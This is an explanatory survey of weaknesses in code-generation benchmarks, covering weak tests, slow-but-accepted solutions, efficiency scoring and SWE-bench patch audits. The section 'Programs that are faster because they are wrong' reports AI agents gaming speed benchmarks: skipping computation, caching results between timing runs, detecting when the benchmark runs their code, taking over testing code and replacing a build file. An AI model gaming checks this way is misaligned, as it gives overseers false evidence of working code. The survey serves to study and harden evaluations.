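If the *n* numbers in the list are all different, the function makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons. A better program goes through the list once, keeps the numbers it has already seen in a set, and looks up each new number there. The last column assumes 100 million comparisons per second, a plausible speed for a compiled language such as C++:

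| Numbers in the list | Comparisons, all pairs | Look-ups, one pass | Time for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 20 | 2 microseconds |
| 200 | 19,900 | 200 | 0.2 milliseconds |
| 20,000 | about 200 million | 20,000 | 2 seconds |
| 200,000 | about 20 billion | 200,000 | 200 seconds |

With 20 numbers, both programs finish within any realistic time limit. The one with the set may even be slower, because a look-up takes longer than a comparison. Under a two-second limit, the all-pairs program starts to fail at about 20,000 numbers, but the tests that dataset builders can copy in full from Codeforces contain at most about 200 numbers.

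Even a long list does not always reveal that the function is slow. The function stops at the first duplicate it finds, so a list of 200,000 copies of the number 7 takes one comparison. A list of random numbers between 1 and 1,000 takes about a thousand. The function is slow only if the list has no duplicates or if it finds one very late.

### Slow solutions in APPS and CodeContests

When Li and colleagues examined 50 accepted programs per dataset by hand, they also recorded which ones gave correct outputs but were too slow for the problem's limits. They report the percentages in the first and last columns, and the middle column is the difference:

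| Dataset | Wrong | Correct but too slow | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 30 (60%) | 5 (10%) | 35 (70%) |
| CodeContests, collected tests only | 31 (62%) | 13 (26%) | 44 (88%) |
| CodeContests, as released | 2 (4%) | 21 (42%) | 23 (46%) |

Among programs that gave correct outputs, the share that were too slow fell from 68% to 44% after the team added tests to CodeContests, though with samples this small, the drop could be due to chance. The number of slow programs rose from 13 to 21 because more programs gave correct outputs in the later sample (48, compared with 19 of the 50 in the earlier one).

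Li and colleagues made the new tests by slightly changing existing inputs, which can expose wrong outputs but rarely slow algorithms. Changing [3, 1, 2] to [3, 1, 3] gives `has_duplicate` a new case that it might get wrong, but it still has only three numbers to compare. More tests of this kind don't help, because the time limit applies to each test separately. Two hundred tests with 20 numbers each need 38,000 comparisons in total, fewer than a single test with 300 numbers.

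The 95% interval for the 46% runs from 33% to 60%. The slow method is often the easiest correct one to write, so the small version of AlphaCode probably found it more often than a strong model would. AlphaCode's ranking in Codeforces contests does not depend on these tests, because Codeforces judged those submissions with its own tests. However, the 34.2% solve rate of AlphaCode's best version on CodeContests may include some slow solutions.

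### How to make an input that takes a long time

A language model can't easily write out a list of 200,000 numbers. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation*, had a model write a short program that generates such inputs instead. They used this method to build EvalPerf, a benchmark of efficiency, from the tasks in HumanEval+ and MBPP+:

1. They sampled programs from 21 open models and kept those that passed the EvalPlus tests.
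2. They showed a code model a reference solution and two worked examples, and had it write 16 input generators per task. Each generator takes a number called the scale, and a larger scale should give a more demanding input.
3. They doubled the scale repeatedly until one of the correct programs ran for 20 seconds or used 16 GB of memory.
4. They kept a task only if every correct program executed more than 10,000 machine instructions, about as many as it takes to print "hello world", and if the programs fell into at least four distinct levels of speed.

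Of the 563 original tasks, 342 had at least ten correct programs to compare, and 121 of those met the conditions in step 4. With the most demanding inputs from EvalPlus instead, only 25 tasks did. So although HumanEval+ and MBPP+ have many tests per task, for most tasks none of those tests separates fast programs from slow ones very well.

One worked example is a function that checks whether a number is prime by trying possible divisors in turn. A large random number is a poor test, because half of all whole numbers are even and the function stops as soon as it tries 2. A large prime makes the function try every candidate, so the generator counts down from the scale until it reaches a prime. The reference solution printed in this example wrongly accepts 4, 6, 8 and 9 as primes because it stops one divisor too early. This error does little harm here, since any number that passes the faulty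 check also makes the function try every candidate.

### From running times to a score

One extreme result can dominate the average speed-up, which is the obvious score to use. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model whose programs are half as fast as another model's on 99 tasks and 100 times as fast on one. Its average speed-up is (99 × 0.5 + 100)/100, or about 1.5, so a reader could wrongly conclude that it usually writes faster code.

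EvalPerf compares each new program with reference solutions of different speeds. A score of 80% means the program matches or beats 80% of the reference solutions for that task. Incorrect programs get no efficiency score, so Liu and colleagues compare two models only on tasks that both solved. Otherwise, a model that solves only easy tasks could look better or worse than it is. In their experiments with 2024 models, asking for fast code didn't reliably produce it and often led to fewer correct programs.

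EffiBench and Mercury, also from 2024, have 1,000 and 1,889 tasks respectively. According to Ma and colleagues, both compare model-written functions with human-written ones. Liu and colleagues criticise EffiBench and similar benchmarks for using inputs that require too little computation and for relying on average speed-ups.

### What makes running time hard to judge

A program's running time varies between runs, partly because other programs are using the processor. In *DeepPERF*, Garg, Moghaddam and colleagues (2022) trained a model to speed up C# code and accepted a faster time only if it passed a significance test and the ranges of the old and new times, excluding outliers, did not overlap. Ma and colleagues gave each job its own processor cores and memory, which kept the variation in their overall score below 0.5%. EvalPerf counts executed instructions instead of seconds, and its scores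 for three models hardly differed between four computers. However, an instruction count leaves out the time a processor spends waiting for memory, so it can miss real improvements. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, an audit of three major benchmarks, found it necessary to identify which tasks give more reliable signals.

Contest time limits are also hard to apply across languages, because the same algorithm usually runs much more slowly in Python than in C++. Li and colleagues note that some harder problems can only be solved in a faster language, yet half of AlphaCode's samples were in Python. A limit chosen for C++ can reject a Python program that uses the right algorithm, while a longer limit for Python can let a poor algorithm through. Large inputs reduce this problem. With 200,000 numbers, comparing all pairs takes about 100,000 times as many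 steps as one pass, so even a limit ten times as long would separate the two programs. With 200 numbers, both finish almost immediately, so the limit would not separate them.

Different algorithms are also slow on different inputs. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one number, divides the others into smaller and larger ones, and sorts each group the same way. A version that always picks the first number is fast on a shuffled list. But on a sorted list of 200,000 different numbers, one of the two groups is always empty, and the sort takes about 20 billion comparisons. EvalPerf's generators are based on one reference solution per task, so they may miss inputs on which only some other algorithm is slow.

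### How well do models speed up real software?

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 tasks from ten software projects whose developers had made the code faster. An agent receives the old code and a performance test. It succeeds if its patch gives correct outputs and achieves at least 95% of the developers' speed-up. Claude 4, the best model tested, produced correct patches for 70% of the tasks but succeeded on fewer than 5%.

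SWE-fficiency has 498 tasks from nine Python libraries. For each task, Ma and colleagues wrote a separate program to measure speed and used the library's existing unit tests to check correctness. An average of about 54,000 of those tests exercise the code that the developers changed. Even so, between 9% and 45% of each model's patches failed the tests. The results for four of the 15 models were:

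| Model | Failed tests | Correct but slower than before | Faster than before, but not than the expert | Faster than the expert | Overall ratio to expert speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 9% | 1% | 47% | 43% | 0.225 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 3% | 34% | 52% | 0.148 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 3% | 36% | 47% | 0.102 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45% | 12% | 30% | 13% | 0.039 |

For the last column, Ma and colleagues combine the tasks with a harmonic mean, which gives very low values a great deal of weight. If a model equalled the expert on 497 tasks and received the minimum ratio of 0.001 on the one remaining task, its overall ratio would be 0.33. Claude's ratio of 0.225 therefore does not mean that it typically achieved a quarter of the expert's speed-up, and it beat the expert on 43% of the tasks. The weight on low values is also why GPT-5.2 could beat the expert more often than Claude and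 still score lower.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026) points out that GSO and SWE-fficiency both rely on improvements that developers had already found. Newer models have also replaced those in the table, which date from 2025. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12 C programs with deliberately introduced inefficiencies. With the agent framework OpenCode, GPT-5.5 made the programs 9.2 times as fast on average (a geometric mean over 11 valid results), and Opus 4.7 made them 7.4 times as fast. These figures come from a single run per task and don't show how the models compare with experts.

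### Programs that are faster because they are wrong

A program can also become faster by leaving out necessary work. If `has_duplicate` compared only neighbouring numbers, it would need at most 199,999 comparisons for 200,000 numbers, and it would pass every test in which the duplicates are next to each other. When speed counts towards the score, this program can score higher than a correct one, so a search for the fastest program that passes may favour it.

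Garg and colleagues' DeepPERF, an early example, generated 100 suggestions for each of 201 C# methods, and 44% of the suggestions passed the projects' unit tests. The researchers timed these and found apparent improvements for 41 methods. For 13 of the 41, the model had produced only invalid suggestions, some of which passed the unit tests even though the researchers had chosen methods that the tests covered well.

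Newer models do this too. Shetty and Jain (2025) reported that up to 30% of a model's attempts at GSO were *reward hacks*, which exploit the scoring instead of doing the intended work, and that these hacks had passed the correctness tests. The percentage is of all attempts, not just successful ones, because a hack can still fall short of the required speed-up. The GSO leaderboard now includes a second score that penalizes detected hacks, such as storing results for reuse or taking control of the testing code.

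Ma and colleagues saw an agent alter a function in the data library pandas that applies a calculation to each group of rows in a table. The altered function returned the table unchanged, which passed the speed test but would give wrong results elsewhere. Other agents tried to save results between timing runs or to detect when the benchmark was running their code, so the team added checks for both.

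In PERFOPT-Bench, apparent speed-ups reached 492.8 times, but the highest that Cui and colleagues could verify was 23.5 times. They found seven cases in which an agent took a shortcut. Some programs produced the expected answers without doing the computation, and one agent replaced a file that the build process was supposed to create. Hidden correctness tests could not rule out such shortcuts, because a program can give the right outputs but be fast only on the benchmark's inputs. An expert also inspected suspicious results, but some were hard to judge because developers legitimately tune software for the data it will process.

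Cui and colleagues then repeated the affected tasks with stricter instructions. One new rule prohibits a dictionary from calculating a value from its key instead of returning the stored value. On a task about solving systems of equations, agents using GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had both taken the same shortcut. Under the new rules, the GPT-5.5 agent made the program 13.1 times as fast, while the Kimi agent's version was slightly slower than the original.

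## How many accepted SWE-bench patches turn out wrong on inspection?

SWE-bench accepts a patch if it passes the tests that came with the developers' own fix. The most careful estimate, based on 877 accepted patches by three coding tools, is that about 11% were certainly wrong, and the true share may be higher. An older study of a weaker tool found 31%, but used a looser definition of "wrong". Project maintainers would have merged fewer than half of the accepted patches they reviewed from later models, but many of their objections were to the code's quality rather than its behavior.

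### Why a pull request's tests are weak judges

The tests in a pull request only have to confirm one known fix. Before merging a change, the project normally runs its other tests too, and a maintainer reads the code. One narrow test can be adequate with those safeguards, but SWE-bench uses it to judge patches from other sources without either of them.

If the developers changed one test file out of 200, SWE-bench runs only that one, so a patch can break features that the other 199 check and still count as a solution.

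OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that a model on SWE-bench never sees the benchmark's tests. The model therefore can't keep changing its patch until they pass, as the early repair tools could, so most wrong patches that pass should be ordinary mistakes that the tests miss.

### Reading accepted patches against the developers' fix

*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue et al., 2024) examined patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4, which was then at the top of the SWE-bench leaderboard. SWE-agent is a tool that lets a language model work on files through typed commands. The leaderboard's records listed 286 tasks as solved, and the logs confirmed that every test had passed for 251 of them. Three of the researchers independently compared each of these 251 patches with the gold patch, then settled their disagreements in discussion.

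The paper's version of October 2024 attributes 31.08% of the passes to weak tests. Aleithan's master's thesis (2025) covers the same 251 patches but classifies some of them differently, and its figure is 24.70%:

| | Paper, October 2024 | Thesis, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 19 |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 33 |
| Changed different files or functions from the gold patch | 9 | 10 |
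| **All passes due to weak tests** | **78 (31.08%)** | **62 (24.70%)** |
| Solution given away in the issue or its comments | 82 (32.67%) | 84 (33.47%) |
| Correct | 91 | 105 |

Leaked solutions are a separate problem, because a model that copies a correct solution still produces a correct patch. They make a score less informative about the model's ability. The thesis also suggests that many of the leaks made no difference. Aleithan removed the hints from the descriptions of 64 leaky issues that another tool, AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o, had solved, and the tool still solved 39 of them.

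The paper reports that SWE-agent's score falls from 12.47% (286 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks) to 3.97% (91 tasks). This drop combines both problems and also includes the 35 patches without confirming logs. Starting with the 251 confirmed passes and removing only the 78 due to weak tests lowers the score from 10.9% to 7.5%.

Even the 31% depends a good deal on judgment, as the thesis's lower figure suggests. The researchers compared the code of the model's patches with that of the gold patches, and could reject a patch without finding an input on which it fails. A patch to a different file isn't necessarily wrong, because there may be more than one place to repair a fault. One of the paper's examples is also doubtful. The task was to let Django, a framework for building websites, go through an ordered set backwards. The set stores its elements as the keys of a dictionary. According to the paper,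 the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary, while the model's patch reverses only the keys and so produces an entirely different output. But in Python, going through a dictionary backwards yields its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as described, should do the same thing.

The share was lower among the 112 passing patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the subset that human annotators had screened. The paper attributes 25 of these passes (22%) to weak tests, and the thesis attributes 19 (17%).

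### Running the tests that SWE-bench leaves out

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) relied more on running code than on reading it. Their study, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, covers all 877 patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted from three tools: CodeStory, Learn-by-Interact and OpenHands.

They began with the simplest remedy and ran all the project's test files, once with the tool's patch and once with the gold patch, to find tests that failed only with the tool's patch. To exclude tests that fail at random, they ran the relevant ones another 20 times with the gold patch. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a check for spaces at the end of a line.

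On average, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed, with rates from 7.2% to 8.4% across the three tools. Excluding these patches lowers the tools' average score from 58.5% to 53.9%. To fix one issue, Django had to save session data in an older format under a certain setting. CodeStory's patch passed the tests that SWE-bench runs, but failed a test of the existing function that reads the older format. That test was in a file that the developers' pull request had not changed.

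This is the most reliable of the SWE-bench figures because it is based on the projects' existing tests rather than on a reader's opinion or tests written by a language model. The pull requests had not changed the omitted test files, so their tests describe behaviour that the developers already wanted to keep.

### How PatchDiff finds differences

A patch can pass all the developers' tests and still be wrong. To look for such cases, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which tries to write a test that gives different results for a tool's patch and the gold patch:

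1. It skips patches that are identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests with each patch and records which functions call which. From these records, it picks functions that the developers' tests call directly and that either contain a change or lead to one. Developers usually have definite expectations about how such functions behave. PatchDiff uses at most ten per patch and prefers those closest to the change.
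3. For each function, it gives GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, both patches and the surrounding code. The model compares the patches and writes ten test files, each meant to pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. If a file doesn't separate the patches and some of its tests fail with both, the model gets two chances to repair it, using the results from the gold patch.
5. PatchDiff discards tests that also call other functions directly. It runs the rest 20 times with each patch and keeps a test if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

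The last condition is lenient, because a test that fails at random in 5% of runs, regardless of the patch, would meet it 46% of the time. However, Wang and colleagues report no such test among the cases they later inspected.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches:

| Tool | Accepted patches | Failed the full developer suite | Differed from the gold patch | Differed but passed the full suite |
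|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 (8.4%) | 91 (29.3%) | 74 |
| Learn-by-Interact | 301 | 23 (7.6%) | 97 (32.2%) | 81 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 (7.2%) | 72 (27.2%) | 60 |
| Total | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 260 (29.6%) | 215 |

PatchDiff found differences for 56 of the 133 patches on which the tools could be compared. Two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none, partly because Pynguin could produce tests for only three of the patches and CoverUp for only 40.

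### A different patch is not necessarily a wrong one

The 29.6% is the share of accepted patches that behave differently from the gold patch on at least one input that PatchDiff tried. It is not an error rate, because a patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still resolve the issue. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes the 7.8% as incorrect patches and the 29.6% as patches with different behaviour.

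To find out how many of the differences were mistakes, one of the researchers studied 77 of the 260 patches by hand and discussed unclear cases with a colleague. They had the issue, the code, both patches and all the test results in front of them:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly wrong | 22 | 28.6% |
| Certainly correct | 4 | 5.2% |
| Uncertain | 51 | 66.2% |

For two of the four correct patches, the difference came from a change in the gold patch unrelated to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff's test used an input the program was never meant to handle.

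The uncertain cases are the largest group because issues often leave details unspecified. In one issue, a user reported that Matplotlib, a plotting library, raised an error when saving a figure because the figure was linked to a *canvas*, the object that displays it on the screen. CodeStory's patch leaves out the link when the figure is saved, and the link is still missing when the figure is loaded. With the gold patch, the loaded figure can access its canvas. Both patches remove the error, and the issue doesn't specify whether the canvas should be available afterwards.

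If the 77 patches are representative, about 74 of the 260 are certainly wrong. Another 23 patches had failed the full developer suite without PatchDiff finding a difference. Together they make up about 11% of the accepted patches:

$$\frac{\frac{22}{77}\cdot 260 + 23}{877} \approx 0.11$$

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong (the false discovery rate). The tools were credited with solving 58.5% of the tasks on average, so their scores were 6.4 percentage points too high. The paper's introduction and results both give 6.4, but the abstract gives 6.2, which does not fit the paper's own counts.

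Wu and colleagues' review of patch correctness reports the raw counts instead and points out that the extrapolation depends on assumptions about the sample. With only 77 patches, the 95% interval for the share of different patches that are wrong is 20% to 39%, or 8% to 14% of all accepted patches. The method of extrapolation matters less. Eleven of the 22 wrong patches had already failed the full developer suite. Counting all 68 patches known to have failed it and extrapolating only for the others gives 11.8%.

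The 51 patches without a verdict are a bigger source of uncertainty. If all of them were wrong, the estimate would rise from 11% to 31%. PatchDiff can also miss wrong patches, especially when such a small model writes the tests.

These unclear cases probably explain much of the gap between this study and *SWE-Bench+*. Aleithan and colleagues tended to count a patch as incomplete if it lacked something the gold patch had, while Wang and colleagues required evidence that the missing part was necessary. The tools Wang and colleagues studied were also much better than SWE-agent with GPT-4, and a higher share of correct attempts lowers the false discovery rate even if the tests stay the same.

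Brand and Denain of Epoch AI estimate that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks are flawed, meaning incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. This is a share of tasks rather than of accepted patches. A clear, solvable task can still have tests that accept a wrong patch, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

### Would the maintainers merge the patches?

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study that added back the other safeguard, code review by a maintainer. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. Two work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 265 of the patches had passed SWE-bench's tests.

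The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, that is, add it to the project's main code. METR did not tell them who had written the patches. It told them that the patches had passed automated tests, and asked them not to object if a patch lacked its own tests.

To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also gave them 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that a patch is wrong, and METR adjusted for this by dividing the merge rates for AI patches by 68%.

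After the adjustment, the models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower when based on the maintainers' verdicts than when based on the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the patches that pass. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The models passed the tests on 56% of the issues on average, so at that gap the maintainers would have merged about 37% of the passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

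The adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. The 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Dividing 37% by the ends of that interval gives an adjusted merge rate between 47% and 70%.

### Broken function and poor quality

For each refusal, the maintainers gave a main reason. Two of the reasons mean that the program is wrong:

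- *Core functionality*: the patch does not properly resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- *Breaks other code*: the patch damages something else in the project.

The third, *code quality*, covers patches that are too verbose or ignore the project's standards. Such a patch may still work, in which case it is not a false positive. METR's refusal rate is therefore much higher than the false discovery rate of the tests, and the two are not directly comparable.

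The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR attributes "a meaningful chunk" of the maintainers' rejections to basic functional failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed with Claude 4 Opus, and maintainers complained only about their quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models.

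The maintainers who reviewed patches for METR seldom rejected one because it broke other code. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul takes this as a sign that patches that pass the tests generally work within the project. But the maintainers could not run the project's tests, and damage to a distant feature is hard to spot by reading a short patch. Wang and colleagues ran the tests and found that 7.8% of accepted patches broke something, so the maintainers may well have missed similar cases.

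METR also tried a milder standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. This reduced the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Some of the rejected patches were thus nearly acceptable and might have been merged after revision in response to comments, but the models had only one attempt and no feedback.

### How far the maintainers' verdicts generalise

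The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could be due to weaker tests or a stricter reviewer. The three projects account for only 19% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, so the average gap could be different for the whole benchmark.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a check of 31 such patches for 27 issues, only one issue had any valid patches. METR did not choose these patches at random, but correcting for the false negatives found in the check hardly changed the results.

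METR's *Research Update* (2025) had already concluded from fewer tasks that automatic scoring overestimates what agents can do. In that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues. METR staff rather than maintainers reviewed the patches, and each task was much larger, averaging more than 500 changed lines compared with about 17 in the later study.

METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, it was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR warns that these values are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length. It is unclear whether the gap between tests and maintainers is growing. The models' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests,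 but this difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR left out GPT-5 and kept only models that had been the best on the benchmark at their release.

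## How many more wrong SWE-bench patches do stronger test suites catch?

An added test can regrade every patch submitted for a task, while a reviewer has to read each new one. Since 2025, several teams have used language models to write extra tests for SWE-bench and run them on patches that the benchmark had already accepted. On SWE-bench Verified, one set of added tests rejected 1% of the accepted patches by leading agents, another rejected 8.5%, and a third rejected almost 20%. These sets were run on many of the same patches, so most of the difference comes from the tests. The highest figure probably includes some correct patches.

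### UTBoost found missing tests and misread logs

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 fairly self-contained tasks. For each task, it gave the model the issue, the developers' tests and an outline of the project's files. The model selected the three files where new tests were most likely to belong, then functions and lines within them, and wrote tests to go there. UTBoost ran the new tests on the gold patch and the accepted patches. When an accepted patch's results differed from the gold patch's, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decided whether the original tests were inadequate.

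One task, from the charting library seaborn, required a curve-fitting function to handle missing values in its two inputs, x and y. The developers' test had values missing from both. An accepted patch by an IBM agent raised an error when only x had missing values, and one of the new tests exposed this.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 | 26 |
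| Accepted patches for those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Rejected by the new tests | 170 (28%) | 92 (16%) |
| Rejected after corrections to log reading | 64 | 79 |
| All patches newly found wrong | 176 | 169 |

The last row adds up to 345 patches. The two rows above it add up to more than that, so some patches must have failed both ways.

On SWE-bench Verified, correcting how SWE-bench reads test logs exposed almost as many wrong patches as the new tests did. SWE-bench identifies passing tests by searching the log for certain patterns. Django sometimes prints a test's name on one line and its description on the next, and SWE-bench then mistook the description, such as "Regression for #9362", for the name. Such mistakes affected the lists of required tests for more than half of the tasks in both subsets.

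The 28% and 16% apply only to tasks whose tests had already proved inadequate, so they are not false discovery rates for the whole benchmark. The corrections changed the rank of 18 entries on the Lite leaderboard and 11 on the Verified one.

### How SWE-ABS attacks a test suite

Some of the same researchers later built a more aggressive tool. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to write the tests and gave it the gold patch from the start:

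1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests, and writes further tests for special cases.
2. It reviews its own tests for details that only the gold patch would satisfy, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them. The gold patch must still pass.
3. A separate program finds the code that the patch affects. It traces which lines supply values to the changed lines, which lines use values from them, and which conditions control them. To keep this manageable, it stays within the same function or class.
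4. SWE-ABS runs the tests, lists the affected lines that none of them executed, and has GPT-5 write tests for those lines.
5. GPT-5 creates up to two altered versions of the gold patch that pass the developers' tests but are meant to behave wrongly. Three language-model judgments decide by majority whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently.
6. If a wrong version passes all the tests so far, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. If a version that behaves like the gold patch fails, GPT-5 relaxes the test responsible.

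A patch for the astronomy library Astropy illustrates the last two steps. Astropy reads a file format in which the word NO marks a missing value, and to resolve the issue, a patch had to make it accept the word in any mix of upper and lower case. GPT-5's altered patch accepted only "NO" and "no". It passed the original tests, which used only those two spellings, but would fail a test with "No".

The judgments in step 5 matter because an altered patch may not contain the intended mistake. In one case, GPT-5 described a change to how Matplotlib draws grid lines, but its code differed from the gold patch only by a missing comment. The researchers labelled 100 altered patches by hand, and their labels matched the models' verdicts on 98.

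Yu and colleagues also measured the effect of each stage on SWE-bench Verified. They call a task strengthened if the new tests reject at least one patch that had passed:

| Tests added | Tasks strengthened | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| First tests only | 190 | 10.34 points |
| With tests for uncovered lines | 198 | 11.30 points |
| With tests against wrong versions | 251 | 14.56 points |

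Most of the effect came from showing a strong model the gold patch and asking it for more tests. Searching for uncovered lines added about one point, and using the wrong versions added about three.

### One in five accepted patches rejected

The researchers collected patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. SWE-bench Verified had accepted 11,041 of the patches. The new tests strengthened 251 of the 500 tasks and rejected 2,184 of the accepted patches, or 19.78%.

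The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and from first place to fifth. The new leader was live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 65.40%. Scores dropped by between 10.6 and 18.4 points. All 30 agents changed rank, but their original scores were within 8.4 points of one another, so small differences in the drops could reorder them.

UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, across 10 tasks. UTBoost's own study had found that 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had inadequate tests. The leading agents of late 2025 may have stopped making some of the mistakes that UTBoost's tests catch. SWE-ABS also used a much stronger model to write its tests.

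### Tests that only the gold patch could pass

Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose added tests still required something specific to the gold patch, despite attempts to loosen them.

In one of them, the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain binary data. The developers fixed the crash with a function that displays such data safely, and they limited its output to 42 characters instead of the normal 240. The issue doesn't mention a limit, but the added test required at most 42 characters, so it would reject a patch that fixed the crash and kept the normal limit.

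The researchers revised the tests for these 53 tasks, and the headline results include the revised tests. Leaving the 53 tasks out gives lower figures:

| | With revised tests for the 53 tasks | Without the 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks strengthened | 251 | 206 |
| Patches rejected | 2,184 | 1,683 |
| Share of the 11,041 accepted patches | 19.8% | 15.2% |
| Average drop in score | 14.56 points | 11.22 points |

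The 53 tasks make up about 11% of the benchmark but account for 501 rejections, or 23% of the total. Even after the revision, the tests for 45 of the 53 rejected at least one accepted patch, compared with 206 of the other 447. Agents may make many mistakes on these tasks, but some of the revised tests may also still be too strict, so 15.2% is the safer figure.

The paper's false-negative rate of 10.6% (53 of 500) is the share of tasks with at least one overly strict test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject, which could be higher or lower. One such test can reject patches from as many as 30 agents.

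The result also depends on which model writes the tests. On a random sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5 and the open model GLM-4.7 each strengthened the tests for 31, but the average drop was 19.4 points with GPT-5's tests and 15.9 with GLM-4.7's.

### A similar drop on SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark with tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its fixes are larger, averaging 107 changed lines across four files, and the best agent in the comparison solved only 45.89% of the tasks. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 sampled tasks, and the average score of 13 agents on the sample fell by 16.46 points.

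Yu and colleagues conclude that a benchmark can be hard for models and still have weak tests. That seems right, but the drop is not directly comparable with the 14.56 points on SWE-bench Verified, because the 150 tasks came only from those that at least one agent had solved. Scores cannot fall on tasks that no agent has solved, so the average drop over the whole benchmark would be smaller.

### STING's surviving variants

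In *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) first looked for gaps in the tests without using any agent's patches, then wrote tests to fill those gaps. Their tool, STING, makes altered versions of the gold patch by applying 32 fixed rules, such as replacing `>` with `>=` or forcing a condition to be always false. It also has GPT-5 mini write 10 altered versions per task. Filters then remove duplicates and versions that appear to behave like the original. A remaining version that still passes the developers' tests is called a *surviving variant*.

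STING found surviving variants for 385 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 77%. Its fixed rules produced survivors for 50 tasks, and its language model produced them for 380. The model had an advantage because it could read the tests and was instructed to write a variant that would probably pass them.

The 77% is therefore the share of tasks for which a deliberate search finds an altered patch that passes. It is weak evidence of how often an agent trying to fix the issue will submit such a patch. Some of these altered patches may also behave exactly like the gold patch despite the filters, which would make the figure too high.

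The next stage provides a check. GPT-5 mini compared each surviving variant with the gold patch and wrote tests to tell them apart. STING kept a test only if:

- the gold patch passed it;
- at least one surviving variant failed it;
- it still passed after harmless rewrites of the gold patch, such as renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop;
- a language model judged that it checked the required behaviour and not a detail of the gold patch.

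The last two conditions removed 23% of the candidate tests. The remaining 1,014 tests cover 211 tasks. Another 174 tasks have surviving variants, but STING added no test that rejects any of them. Those variants may be wrong in ways that are hard to test, or they may be correct.

In the 211 tasks, the developers' tests executed an average of only 41% of the lines in the code around the fix. The added tests raised this to 52%.

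The share of tasks in which a wrong patch passes the tests varies widely between studies. Zhang cites an audit by Rajan (2026) of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training coding agents. In that audit, a wrong patch passed the tests for between 25% and 28.5% of the tasks. That figure and STING's 77% can both be right, because they depend on which wrong patches each study tried.

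### How much the top ten agents lost

Li and colleagues ran STING's tests on patches by the ten highest-ranked agents with public submissions. The tests rejected 21 to 45 patches per agent, which lowered the agents' scores on the 500 tasks by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. The paper writes these drops with a percent sign, but the patch counts confirm that they are points. For TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, the paper prints a new score of 71.40%, but the 32 rejected patches should lower its score from 78.80% to 72.40%.

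Across all ten agents, STING rejected 329 patches. Their original scores imply about 3,850 accepted patches, so the share rejected was 8.5%.

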